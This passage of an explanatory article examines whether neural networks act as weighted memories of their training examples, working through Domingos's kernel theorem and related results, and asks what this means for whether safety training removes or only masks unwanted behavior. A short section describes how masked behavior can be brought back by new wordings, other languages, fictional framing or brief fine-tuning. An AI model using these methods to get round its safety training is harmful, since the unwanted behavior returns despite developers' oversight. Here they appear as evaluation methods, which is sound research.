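# Is a trained neural network a weighted memory of its examples, and what would that mean for safety training?

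## Stored examples, learned features and safety training: the basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by working through examples. Neural networks underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Their designers choose the procedure and the data, but nobody specifies what the finished weights contain, and there are two competing accounts of what that is.

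On the exemplar view, a trained network is in effect a weighted store of its training examples, and its output for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each of them. On the feature-learning view, training builds internal quantities, called features, which the network applies to new inputs. The examples shape those features, but the network does not need a record of the examples after training.

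The disagreement matters in practice because it is unclear whether safety training, such as training a chatbot not to help with crimes, removes the unwanted behavior from a network or only suppresses it.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) describes a network as a chain of simple functions, each applied to the output of the one before. Many multiply their input by a table of weights and add a constant. Simple nonlinear steps come between these, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The numbers passed along the chain are called the network's activations.

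Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For one example, the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, for example by squaring the difference. For a whole dataset, it is the average over the examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then recomputes the slopes and repeats. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

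In a simple example, a network has a single weight w that multiplies its input. The only training example is the input 2 with the desired output 6, and w starts at 1. The output is then 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes up by 1.6 to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and cuts the error to 0.64. Further steps bring w closer to 3.

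Real training works the same way on a much larger scale. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that modern systems have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Computing the gradient over all that data at every step would take too long, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples each time. With either method, each step averages contributions from individual examples, and each contribution pushes the weights in the direction that would lower the loss on its own example. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about what the contributions produce together.

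### Pretraining, fine-tuning and safety training

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its developers do not want it to produce.

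Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It still uses gradient descent, but it starts from the pretrained weights. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to stop unwanted behavior or instill wanted behavior.

The simpler form of safety training uses supervised examples. Developers write, or have a model write, requests paired with good responses, such as a polite refusal to explain how to forge a prescription. Training then makes those responses more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments about the model's answers. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people pick the better ones. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more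 likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. So the training examples in RLHF are largely the model's own outputs, with scores attached.

### Kernel machines and features

The exemplar view borrows its mathematics from an older kind of learning system. A kernel is a function that gives a number for how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine stores training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, attaches a coefficient a to each, and outputs a weighted sum of similarities for a new input x:

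f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here K is the kernel and b is a constant. Suppose such a machine decides whether a chatbot should refuse a request, and a positive total means refusal. It has three stored requests, with positive coefficients for the two that deserved a refusal, and b is zero. The new request is "How do I open a front door without the key?" The table shows the calculation of the total with two kernels, one that compares meanings and one that counts shared words. All the numbers are invented.

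| Stored request | Coefficient | Similarity in meaning | Product | Similarity in words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick a lock? | +1.0 | 0.9 | +0.90 | 0.3 | +0.30 |
| How do I forge a prescription? | +0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| How do I open a stuck jar? | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.8 | −0.80 |
| Total | | | +0.65 | | −0.40 |

The machine refuses with the first kernel and complies with the second, although the stored examples and their coefficients are the same. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on the kernel. Courtois and colleagues note that in most applications a person chooses the kernel in advance to suit the data, and an optimization algorithm then sets the coefficients. If the kernel decreases with distance, the closest stored examples dominate the sum, and one can trace any output back to them.

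A kernel machine does not have to keep its examples as a list. Under a fairly mild mathematical condition, a kernel is equal to a dot product, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The function φ turns each input into a list of numbers, and the dot product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. That makes it possible to do the sum over examples once, ahead of time:

a₁φ(x)·φ(x₁) + a₂φ(x)·φ(x₂) + … = φ(x)·[a₁φ(x₁) + a₂φ(x₂) + …]

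The bracket on the right is one list of numbers, and its length stays the same as more examples are added. It is made entirely of examples, but someone inspecting it would not find them stored separately. Domingos (2020) concludes from a theorem in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that the weights of a deep network are this kind of blend.

The entries of φ(x) are also features in a sense, but in an ordinary kernel machine φ is fixed before training begins. The feature-learning view concerns features that training itself produces. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activations that predicts some concept and is causally relevant to it.

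Refusal in language models is an example. At any one layer, a model's activations for a token form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Researchers have found a direction in that space connected with refusal, and they can make a model more or less likely to refuse by shifting the point along it. A quantity like this could apply to both a request about locks and one about prescriptions, whether or not the training data held anything similar.

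Researchers still disagree about what counts as feature learning. According to Simon and colleagues, everyone agrees that it at least requires the activations for a given input to change from their values at the start of training. This happens in what theorists call the rich regime, but in the lazy regime the weights change so little that the activations stay almost the same.

### Exemplars and rules in psychology

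Long before the debate about language models, psychologists had a similar one about how a person who has seen some members of a category classifies a new object. One answer was that people extract something general, such as a rule or an average member (a "prototype"). Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed instead that people's judgments derive entirely from the particular cases they remember.

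In their theory, the evidence that a new item belongs to a category is its total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to all remembered items. The similarity between two items is the product of their similarities on each property, so one serious mismatch can outweigh many matches. They point out that a mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but nobody is tempted to classify it as one.

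In their small example, objects have four properties, such as color and size, each written as 1 or 0. A person has seen 1110 and 1010 in category A, and 0001 and 1100 in category B, and now sees 1101. Suppose each mismatch halves the similarity. The new object differs from the A items in two and three places, so its similarity to A is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. It differs from the B items in two places and one, so its similarity to B is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The evidence for B is 0.75 out of a total of 1.125, or two thirds.

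Robert Nosofsky extended this into the Generalized Context Model, in which objects are points in a psychological space and similarity falls off exponentially with the distance between them. *The generalized context model* (2012), a textbook chapter, uses birds as an example. In the model, a person's category "bird" is the collection of sparrows, robins, eagles and ostriches they have come across, with no added definition or summary. An object's total similarity to the examples in a category is a kernel machine's weighted sum, with the frequency of each example as its coefficient.

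An exemplar model can also match people's judgments when the category follows a rule. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky tested the model on data from a 1977 experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs. The experimenters had assigned each description to a club by a counting rule over age, education and marital status. The model contained no rule and had one adjustable parameter, yet it ranked the descriptions in nearly the same order as people's ratings did (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). People had been most confident about the two "purest" descriptions, which they had never seen during training, and other researchers had taken this as a sign of abstraction. The exemplar model predicted the same result, because those descriptions were the most similar to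 members of their own club relative to members of the other.

Rule-like behavior on regular material is not evidence that a model has learned a rule. When a category is regular, the items that satisfy the rule also tend to resemble one another, so a new item's nearest neighbors already have the label that the rule would assign. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) fitted rule models and exemplar models to the same vocabulary and had them turn invented adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" regularly take "-ity" and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", and on these every model gave the same answers. For adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", where English usage varies, the models all agreed on only 54% of the words.

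Averaging people's answers can also hide the difference. In *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993), 227 students learned which of two planets cartoon rocket ships came from, then classified seven new ships. A model that looks for simple rules and memorizes the exceptions accounted for 99.1% of the variance in the average answers of the better learners, and an exemplar model accounted for 98.6%. Among the individual answers, three ways of sorting the new ships stood out. Two matched a rule about a single part of the ship, and the third matched similarity to the ships already seen. Each model greatly underestimated how common the other's patterns were.

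A later review, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, also found that the data favored neither theory exclusively. People used rules when the objects were easy to confuse and exemplars when they were distinct. Hahn and Chater (1998) suspected that the two families of theory are too varied to be judged as a whole, and that experiments can perhaps only test particular models. The same caution applies to networks, because "similarity" makes a definite prediction only once we specify how to measure it, as the request about the front door illustrates.

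### Removal and masking

Safety training can remove a behavior or only mask it, and the two outcomes look much the same from outside. A removed behavior is absent across inputs, and teaching it again takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A masked behavior is absent on the inputs that testers tried but returns on others, or after a little further training.

The most direct test is to try inputs unlike those in the safety training, such as new wordings, other languages, or a harmful request inside a piece of fiction. If the behavior comes back, it was masked. If it does not, it may still be masked, because behavioral tests cannot verify that a capability is absent, as Barez and colleagues observe.

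Measuring how quickly a model relearns a behavior avoids part of this problem. An experimenter takes the safety-trained model and a comparison model that never had the behavior, fine-tunes both on the same examples of it, and counts the training steps each needs to reach the same level. If the comparison model needs a thousand steps and the safety-trained model needs twenty, safety training probably did not remove the behavior. The comparison is necessary because some behaviors are easy to teach to any capable model, and quick relearning of those would be little evidence that the behavior had remained. The comparison model is expensive to produce because it should ideally differ from the safety-trained model only in never having had the behavior, which may require pretraining a second model from scratch on filtered data.

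Researchers can also look inside the model for traces of an answer it no longer gives. They may train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to test whether the activations still carry the information behind that answer. Or they may alter the activations directly and see whether the behavior returns.

These tests can give conflicting results. A model might refuse under every prompt that testers can think of and still relearn the behavior in twenty training steps. A probe might detect information that no longer affects what the model does. The traces would then suggest masking, while the outputs and the amount of training needed to relearn the behavior would suggest removal. A search for traces can also miss some of them. Barez and colleagues warn that the refusal direction may be only one of several structures that bear on refusal, so the disappearance of one known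 structure does not rule out others. Removal is defined by the model's behavior and by how much training it takes to relearn what was removed, so an internal trace is indirect evidence. It gives reason to suspect that some untried prompt, or a short run of further training, would bring the behavior back.

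## The case that a network is a weighted memory of its examples

The main argument for the exemplar view is a 2020 theorem by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington's Allen School. In *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, an interview on the school's website, he said that "all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples" and compare new ones with them. He called this similarity-based learning, a method that dates from the 1950s, and said it was a shock to discover that deep learning did nothing more.

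The theorem applies to a model of any architecture trained by gradient descent, as long as the output and the loss are differentiable. The proof uses only the chain rule and an integral.

### Domingos's theorem, step by step

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x. For simplicity, the output is a single number. The training inputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, with desired outputs y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss L is the sum of the losses on the individual examples.

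Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in separate steps. Domingos takes the limit as the steps shrink toward zero, so that the weights w follow a smooth curve over a training time t. The update rule then becomes a differential equation, which mathematicians call gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Now take a new input x that is not in the training data. The network's output for it still changes during training, because the weights change. By the chain rule, one can find the rate of that change by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to each weight by the speed at which that weight is moving, and adding up the results. If ∇f(x) is the list of those slopes, then

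df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L(w)

Each training example affects the loss only through the network's output for that example. Applying the chain rule again therefore breaks ∇L(w) into one piece per example, L′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ). The factor L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i rises as the output for it rises. If the loss is half the squared difference, L′ᵢ is simply the current error, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Substituting the pieces gives

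df(x)/dt = −L′₁ ∇f(x)·∇f(x₁) − L′₂ ∇f(x)·∇f(x₂) − …

The dot product ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) is the tangent kernel of the two inputs, written Kₜ(x, xᵢ) below because it depends on the weights at time t. It is large and positive when the weight changes that would raise the output for xᵢ would also raise the output for x. So at every moment, each example shifts the output for x in proportion to the example's remaining error and its similarity to x. Courtois and colleagues point out that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine.

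Integrating over the whole of training adds up these changes:

f(x) = f₀(x) − ∫L′₁Kₜ(x, x₁)dt − ∫L′₂Kₜ(x, x₂)dt − …

Here f₀ is the network before training. To reach the usual form of a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each integral by the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) = ∫Kₜ(x, xᵢ)dt. That leaves an average of L′ᵢ over training, which gives more weight to the moments when the tangent kernel was large. With its sign reversed, this average is the coefficient aᵢ:

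f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + f₀(x)

An example tends to have a large coefficient if the network's error on it was large for much of training. The coefficients also depend on the new input, but only through the kernels, as Domingos notes in his talk slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*.

### A prediction split between two examples

A network with one weight shows how the formula divides up a prediction. Let f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, and let the training examples be (1, 1) and (2, 2), each with half the squared error as its loss. The slope of the output with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel of two inputs is their product and stays the same throughout training.

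When the weight is w, the output falls short of its target by 1 − w on the example (1, 1) and by 2(1 − w) on (2, 2). Gradient flow multiplies each shortfall by the example's input and adds the results, so dw/dt = (1 − w) + 4(1 − w) = 5(1 − w). The solution is w = 1 − e^(−5t), which approaches 1. The integral of 1 − w over all of training is 1/5.

The trained network predicts 3 for the input x = 3, and none of that prediction comes from the untrained network. The table shows where the prediction comes from.

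| Training example | Tangent kernel with x = 3 | Shortfall added up over training | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The example (2, 2) counts four times as much as (1, 1) because its error and its similarity to the new input are both twice as large. The two examples contribute to the weight in the same ratio, 0.2 from (1, 1) and 0.8 from (2, 2), but the network stores only the total, 1.

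Courtois and colleagues show that the formula also holds exactly for steps of finite size in linear models like this one. The split here is 0.6 and 2.4 for any learning rate small enough for training to converge.

### What Domingos concludes

Domingos calls the blend of examples in a deep network's weights a superposition. On his account, it is a sum of the model's gradients at each example, scaled by how much that example mattered. In the interview, he compares this to computing 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9 as 3 × 21. The analogy is exact for the one-weight network but looser for a deep network, where the gradient at the new input also changes during training, so there is no single "3" to factor out.

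Superposition would explain how a network could use so many examples so efficiently. A million images of a million pixels each would take up terabytes, but if Domingos is right, a single pass through the network compares a new image with all of them. The theorem would also help explain why networks that generalize well often seem to reproduce whole training examples.

Domingos's most controversial conclusion is that there is "not much representation learning going on inside these networks", as he told the interviewer. Researchers commonly credit deep learning's success to its ability to discover new representations of data, but he argues that the features in the path kernel are the gradients of a function whose form the designers fixed before training, and that gradient descent only selects among them.

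In Domingos's account, a network can treat inputs as similar even when they don't look alike, because its architecture builds knowledge into the kernel. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same operations at every position in an image, so its kernel can treat a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner as similar. Domingos also notes that the peaks of a sine wave are all close in gradient space, however far apart they are as inputs. The exemplar view is therefore compatible with a chatbot treating a request in English and its French translation as near neighbors.

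Domingos also uses the theorem to explain why networks are brittle. For example, a small change to a picture of a car can make a network label it an ostrich. Kernel methods in high-dimensional spaces tend to become less accurate quickly as a new input moves away from the nearest training example, and he argues that deep networks fail for the same reason.

The theorem alone does not establish that explanation, because not every kernel fades with distance. The one-weight network gives the right answer at x = 3, which lies outside its training range, and would also be right at x = 1,000. Courtois and colleagues looked for the limits of such extrapolation by training a network to fill in the inside of a shape, given its outline. This task has a simple exact solution, which is to move along each row of pixels, count the border pixels passed so far, and fill in wherever the count is odd. A standard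 image network reached almost 100% accuracy. On a more complicated shape than it had seen in training, however, the overlap between its answer and the correct one was only 51% of the area covered by either one.

They then designed a network for single rows of pixels that could, with the right weights, carry out the counting procedure exactly. Training never produced those weights in narrow versions unless they started very close to them. It always did in versions at or above a certain width, and one of these, trained on rows with 10 border pixels, made almost no errors on rows with 20. Domingos's formula, with its error term for finite steps, covers both the image network that failed on unfamiliar shapes and the row network that learned the general procedure. The formula therefore does not imply brittleness, which is instead evidence about the kernel a particular network ends up with.

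### Older roots and the dual form

The idea is much older for single-layer networks. In 1964, Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer showed that the perceptron, an early one-layer network, has two equivalent forms. It can multiply the input by its weights (the "primal" form), or take the dot product of the input with each training example, multiply each result by a coefficient, and add them up (the "dual" form). The two agree because training a perceptron only adds multiples of the training inputs to its weights. Domingos presents his theorem as generalizing this result to networks with many layers.

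Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, generalize it differently, by treating each linear layer of a deep network separately. A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. At each training step, gradient descent adds to W the product of the input the layer received, xₜ, and an error signal eₜ, which is the direction in which the layer's output should have moved, scaled by the learning rate. If W₀ is the table before training, the trained layer's output for a new input x is

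Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁·x) + e₂(x₂·x) + …

This has the form of attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind chatbots. Attention compares a query with a list of keys and returns a sum of the values attached to those keys, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Here the query is the new input, the keys are all the inputs the layer received during training, and the values are the error signals. Each weight is the dot product of the query and a key, without the step that makes the weights in a standard transformer add up to one.

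The identity is exact for steps of any size. Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is therefore "forgotten", because every training input remains in the sum and the only limit on what the layer can remember is how well the dot product retrieves it. Above the first layer, however, the keys are activations that earlier layers computed, not raw examples. Someone who believes that networks learn features can accept the formula for those layers and say that the dot product compares features.

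The dual form is impractical for running a network, because the memory it needs grows with every training input. Irie and colleagues used it to see which training inputs a network draws on. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and recorded the 384,000 inputs that each of its three linear layers received during training. The network classified 97% of test images correctly. For each test image, they added up the attention weights on the training images of each digit. When the network was right, the digit with the largest total matched its answer for 75% of images in the first layer and 85% in the last. The attention weights also partly tracked the network's mistakes. When it was wrong, the largest total matched its wrong answer 50% to 60% of the time and the true digit about 20% of the time.

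For one test image of a 6, some training images of 0 scored as high as the best-matching 6s or higher, and the 6s scored higher only in total. There was also no clear sign that recent training images counted for more than old ones.

A second network was trained on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that uses the same ten labels. For a picture of an ankle boot (label 9), the best matches in the first layer were mostly other ankle boots. In the last layer, the top three matches included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. The last layer was matching images partly by label rather than appearance.

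Irie and colleagues then trained a network on digits first and on clothing afterwards. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case it misclassified a clear 1 as a 3. The training images of 1s still had high attention weights, but so did the images of dresses, which also have label 3, and in the last layer the dresses dominated. The researchers note that the network would classify digits as well as before if one could leave the clothing images out of the sum. This is true because deleting the later terms restores the weights from before the clothing training. But deleting them requires a record of the later updates, and the network stores only the sum of all its updates.

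They also tried two small language models, one of which they trained on Wikipedia articles. The test text came from an article about a warship and ended with "Her principal". The best matches in the training text were "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary", all from articles about warships. "Her first", from a sentence about the singer Nina Simone, was not among them, although the sentence had a similar structure.

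These results show that the matches are often meaningful, but they leave out the error signals, which are the other half of the formula. An attention weight measures how well a stored input matches the new one, and the error signal paired with that stored input determines what it contributes. When Irie and colleagues took the size of the error signals into account, they found no consistent pattern. They also say that the method shows which examples a network combines but not how the combination produces a sensible answer, and that it cannot be applied to a finished network whose training nobody recorded.

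### An exact kernel for steps of finite size

Domingos's proof assumes infinitely small steps, which practical training does not use. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for discrete steps, but its error grows with the squares of the step sizes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed the error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* by following the path that training actually takes.

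For each training step, the derivation uses a straight line from the weights before the step to the weights after it. It takes the training examples' gradients at the start of the line, because those gradients determined the step. The gradient at the new input changes along the line, so the derivation uses its average. Each example's exact contribution to the change in output is the dot product of this average with the example's gradient, multiplied by the learning rate and the example's loss derivative.

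Adding up the steps gives a set of kernel machines, one per step. They merge into a single kernel machine with constant coefficients if each example's loss derivative stays the same throughout training. Bell and colleagues achieve this for classifiers by treating the last operation, which turns raw scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network rather than the loss. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative is −1 for that class and 0 for the others, however well the network is doing. With a squared loss, the derivative is the error, which shrinks during training, so the separate machines do not merge in this way.

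The untrained network must also give the same output for every input. Setting the final layer's weights to zero ensures this. The kernel needs each input to be marked as a training input or a test input, because it treats the gradients of the two differently.

Bell and colleagues computed the kernel for two real networks. The smaller had one hidden layer and learned to separate three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. With 100 sample points along each training step, the kernel machine reproduced its outputs to the limit of the computer's precision. The other was a convolutional network for MNIST. With a single sample point per step, which amounts to the older approximation, the kernel machine's predictions did not match the network's. An accurate match required 200 points per step. So for practical step sizes, the gap between Domingos's limit and real training can be large, but sampling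 more points along each step can close it.

The exact kernel did not behave like an ordinary measure of closeness. In the experiment with three clusters, a training point's contribution was not proportional to its distance from the test point. Points near the boundary between classes counted slightly more than others, probably because they were the last ones the network got wrong. In most directions, kernel values rose and the model's estimated uncertainty fell with distance from the training data. Bell and colleagues suggest that the network mainly fits a transformation of the whole space, using a broad aggregate of the data, and then does a trivial calculation on the result. This is very different from looking up a few similar cases, although the sum over examples is exact.

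### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Practical training also uses random batches of examples, and usually a more elaborate update rule than plain gradient descent. Domingos handled batches by leaving out the terms for examples outside the current batch, but he left most other variants as an open problem.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, prove versions of the theorem for four training methods. They replace the sequence of random steps with a continuous path that has random noise added to it and that matches the real steps on average. In each case, the expected output of the trained network is the initial output plus a sum of kernel comparisons with the training examples, up to a small error:

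- With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the kernel is the familiar tangent kernel, averaged over the noisy paths. The error is proportional to the learning rate.
- Momentum adds a fading trace of earlier gradients to each update. The kernel therefore compares the new input's gradient at one time with a training example's gradient at an earlier time, and discounts the comparison exponentially as the gap grows.
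- RMSprop takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have recently been large. The kernel gives those weights less say in what counts as similar.
- Adam, which along with its variants is the usual choice for language models, combines momentum with this rescaling. Its error shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate.

These results describe the average over many possible training runs, but a developer has only one. They also require smooth activation functions, which rules out the common step of replacing negative numbers with zero. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) addresses the first limitation by estimating how far a single run is likely to differ from the average under SGD. It also derives the largest corrections to the formula. One is another sum of comparisons with training examples, weighted by the curvature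 of the loss. Another comes from the randomness of the batches and grows as the batches get smaller. This second correction depends on how the training gradients scatter and on how the output for the new input curves as the weights change, so it is not a similarity between that input and any example. With a finite learning rate and small batches, part of the prediction therefore does not come from kernel comparisons with examples, though that part is small when the learning rate is small.

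*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* reports experiments that track the kernel during training. In one, a network learned to tell points on a circle from points inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a given point by ordinary distance included both classes, but as training went on, the 100 nearest by the tangent kernel came to share that point's label. With MNIST and with CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, images of different classes were similar under the kernel before training. Afterwards, similarity was high within each class and close to zero between classes. Both image networks used the activation function that the theorems exclude, so their results illustrate the theory under conditions its proof does not cover.

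Other experiments used inputs unlike the training data. After a network had trained only on the digits 0 to 4, its gradients for those digits formed separate clusters, while its gradients for 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits did fairly well on printed versions of seven of them and badly on 6, 7 and 9. Its accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions were more similar under the kernel. Letters such as M and V had low similarity to every digit. Guo and colleagues take these results as evidence that the network mainly memorizes and interpolates. But the results are weak evidence against the feature-learning view, because a network that had learned features suited only to the digits in its training data would probably produce them too.

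A smaller experiment shows one way such failures happen. Guo and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units on the line y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. Each unit switches on only when the input passes a threshold. When one unit's threshold was 2, no training example switched it on, so training never adjusted it. Inputs above 2 switched it on, and its untrained weights affected the answer. The test error stayed higher than in a network whose thresholds all lay within the training range. In kernel terms, the gradient at the new input had nonzero entries where the gradient of every training example was zero, so no example could correct the corresponding weights.

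Guo and colleagues call their interpretation a "feature-space memory" view. Training stores information from the examples in the geometry of the network's gradients, and the network responds to a new input by retrieving that information and combining it according to the kernel. Like Domingos, they doubt that networks discover representations, and they describe gradient descent as selecting features from a space that the architecture has fixed. But their own measurements show that this selection has a large effect. The kernel could not separate 3s from 8s at the start of training but could by the end, and a new image's nearest neighbors mostly have the right label only because training has changed which images count as near.

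## The objection that the kernel theorem says too little

Courtois et al. and Bell et al. accept Domingos's proof but point out that its result is not quite a kernel machine. A broader objection is that the theorem is true but explains little about how neural networks work, because so many other functions can also be written as a weighted sum over examples.

### Coefficients that depend on the new input

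Bell and colleagues use a strict definition of a kernel machine, in which the coefficients do not depend on the new input and b is constant. Domingos's formula meets neither condition, as he acknowledges in a remark on the theorem. Each coefficient comes from an average whose weights depend on the new input, and b is the untrained network's output, which also varies with the input.

This matters because any function fits the form if the coefficients can vary freely with x. For any function f and any kernel K that is never zero, setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and setting b and the other coefficients to zero makes the sum equal f(x) everywhere, even if f has nothing to do with the example x₁. Any content the theorem has must therefore come from the particular coefficients in the proof.

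Those coefficients can be undefined. Suppose the tangent kernel between an example and a new input is +1 in the first half of training and −1 in the second, while the network's shortfall on the example is 1 and then 0.5. The example contributes (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5 to the prediction, but the path kernel is 1 − 1 = 0, so the coefficient would be 0.5 divided by zero.

Courtois and colleagues find the coefficients' dependence on the new input "difficult to interpret" and suggest stopping the derivation one line earlier, before the division. At any moment, the network's rate of change is a kernel machine in the strict sense, because its coefficients are the current errors with their signs reversed, and these are the same for every new input. The trained network is the untrained one plus the accumulated output of a long series of these machines. Each machine has a different kernel, so the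 series has no single kernel to analyze, as Bell and colleagues note.

Domingos also answers the objection by including the errors in the kernel, which makes every coefficient −1. But the result isn't a valid kernel, because a kernel has to be symmetric and this function uses the error on the training example but not on the new input. Bell and colleagues' exact kernel for classifiers is valid and has constant coefficients, because they treat the log-softmax, the step that produces log-probabilities, as part of the network.

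The errors have moved from the coefficient into the kernel, however. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class is 1 − p times the gradient of the raw score, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. This factor shrinks from 0.5 when the network is undecided to 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the correct class. The kernel therefore reflects both how similar two inputs are and how well the network has already learned them.

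In Bell and colleagues' version, b is constant because the last layer starts at zero. This isn't possible in fine-tuning, where b is the output of the whole pretrained model. When the formula is applied only to a fine-tuning run, it therefore does not explain anything the model learned in pretraining.

### A kernel that training produces

The path kernel, unlike a kernel chosen in advance, depends on the path the weights take during training, and therefore on the labels, the initial weights and the order of the batches. Nobody can calculate it until training is over.

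If the kernel may depend on the finished function, any function g that is not zero everywhere can be written as a kernel machine. The product K(x, x′) = g(x)g(x′) is a valid kernel. If the machine stores one example x₁ for which g is not zero, with the coefficient 1/g(x₁), its output for any x is exactly g(x). A chess program's scoring function would therefore count as a weighted memory of a single position. The path kernel is less artificial, because gradient descent determines it, but the existence of a suitable kernel does not by itself show that a network is a memory of its examples in any useful sense.

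*Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), a set of online notes, draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorem, arguing that it justifies using kernel methods to analyze deep networks in both the lazy and the rich regime. But much of kernel theory assumes a fixed kernel. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) says that deep networks are "outside the reach of kernel theory" precisely because their features adapt to data. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), also concludes that a fixed kernel cannot capture feature learning.

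Deep networks also differ from kernel methods in practice. According to *A blitz through classical statistical learning theory* (2021), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, deep networks can often use extra computation to get better results on the same data, which kernel methods cannot do. The post quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who once accidentally left a model training over a winter break and found in January that it was state of the art.

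The theorem also does not settle whether the exemplar view or the feature-learning view is right. Domingos uses it to argue that networks do little representation learning. But Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, adopt the path kernel because it reflects the feature learning that a fixed kernel leaves out. They test a quantum counterpart of neural networks on noisy clusters of points, where diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same class. Ordinary networks solve this problem almost as well as possible, while fixed tangent kernels fail. In the quantum version, the path kernel did better than the fixed one. If training builds new features, the tangent kernel changes with them, and the path kernel adds up these changing kernels over training. A network can therefore satisfy Domingos's formula by learning features.

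### Where the kernel explains predictions

Courtois and colleagues tested how much the kernel explains in small networks trained with plain gradient descent. In the simplest task, 1,024 points lay either on a circle of radius 1 or within 0.5 of its center. The network classified all of them correctly and put the boundary at a radius of about 0.75, halfway between the two groups. The 100 training points most similar to a given point under the tangent kernel were roughly the 100 nearest by ordinary distance, so this network can naturally be described as comparing new points with nearby examples.

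They also trained a standard linear classifier on the network's gradients for these points, and it separated the two groups perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any perfectly accurate network with a linear last layer would give the same result, whether it works by similarity or by a rule. Courtois and colleagues show that some weighted sum of the entries in such a network's gradient reproduces the network's output.

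In a harder task, each row had 64 positions, two of them marked, and the network had to decide whether position 32 was between the marks. After training on 1,024 rows, it answered correctly for all 2,016 possible rows. Under the tangent kernel, the most similar rows were those with exactly one mark in common. These are also the closest rows by ordinary distance, and they often have different answers. For example, marks at 10 and 40 enclose position 32, but marks at 10 and 20 do not. When Courtois and colleagues plotted the gradients, the rows fell into three groups, with both marks left of the middle, both right of it, or one on each side. The kernel therefore contained useful structure, but the researchers found it very hard to work out from similarities alone how the network told the classes apart.

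With more than two marks, plain gradient descent no longer produced networks that stayed accurate outside the training data. Adam did, but no version of the theorem covered Adam at the time. For the two-dimensional shape-filling task, calculating the kernel required too much compute. Courtois and colleagues take the network's failure on complicated shapes as support for Domingos's interpretation, but they could not check whether those shapes were dissimilar to the training examples under the kernel.

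### An identity that holds whether or not a network generalizes

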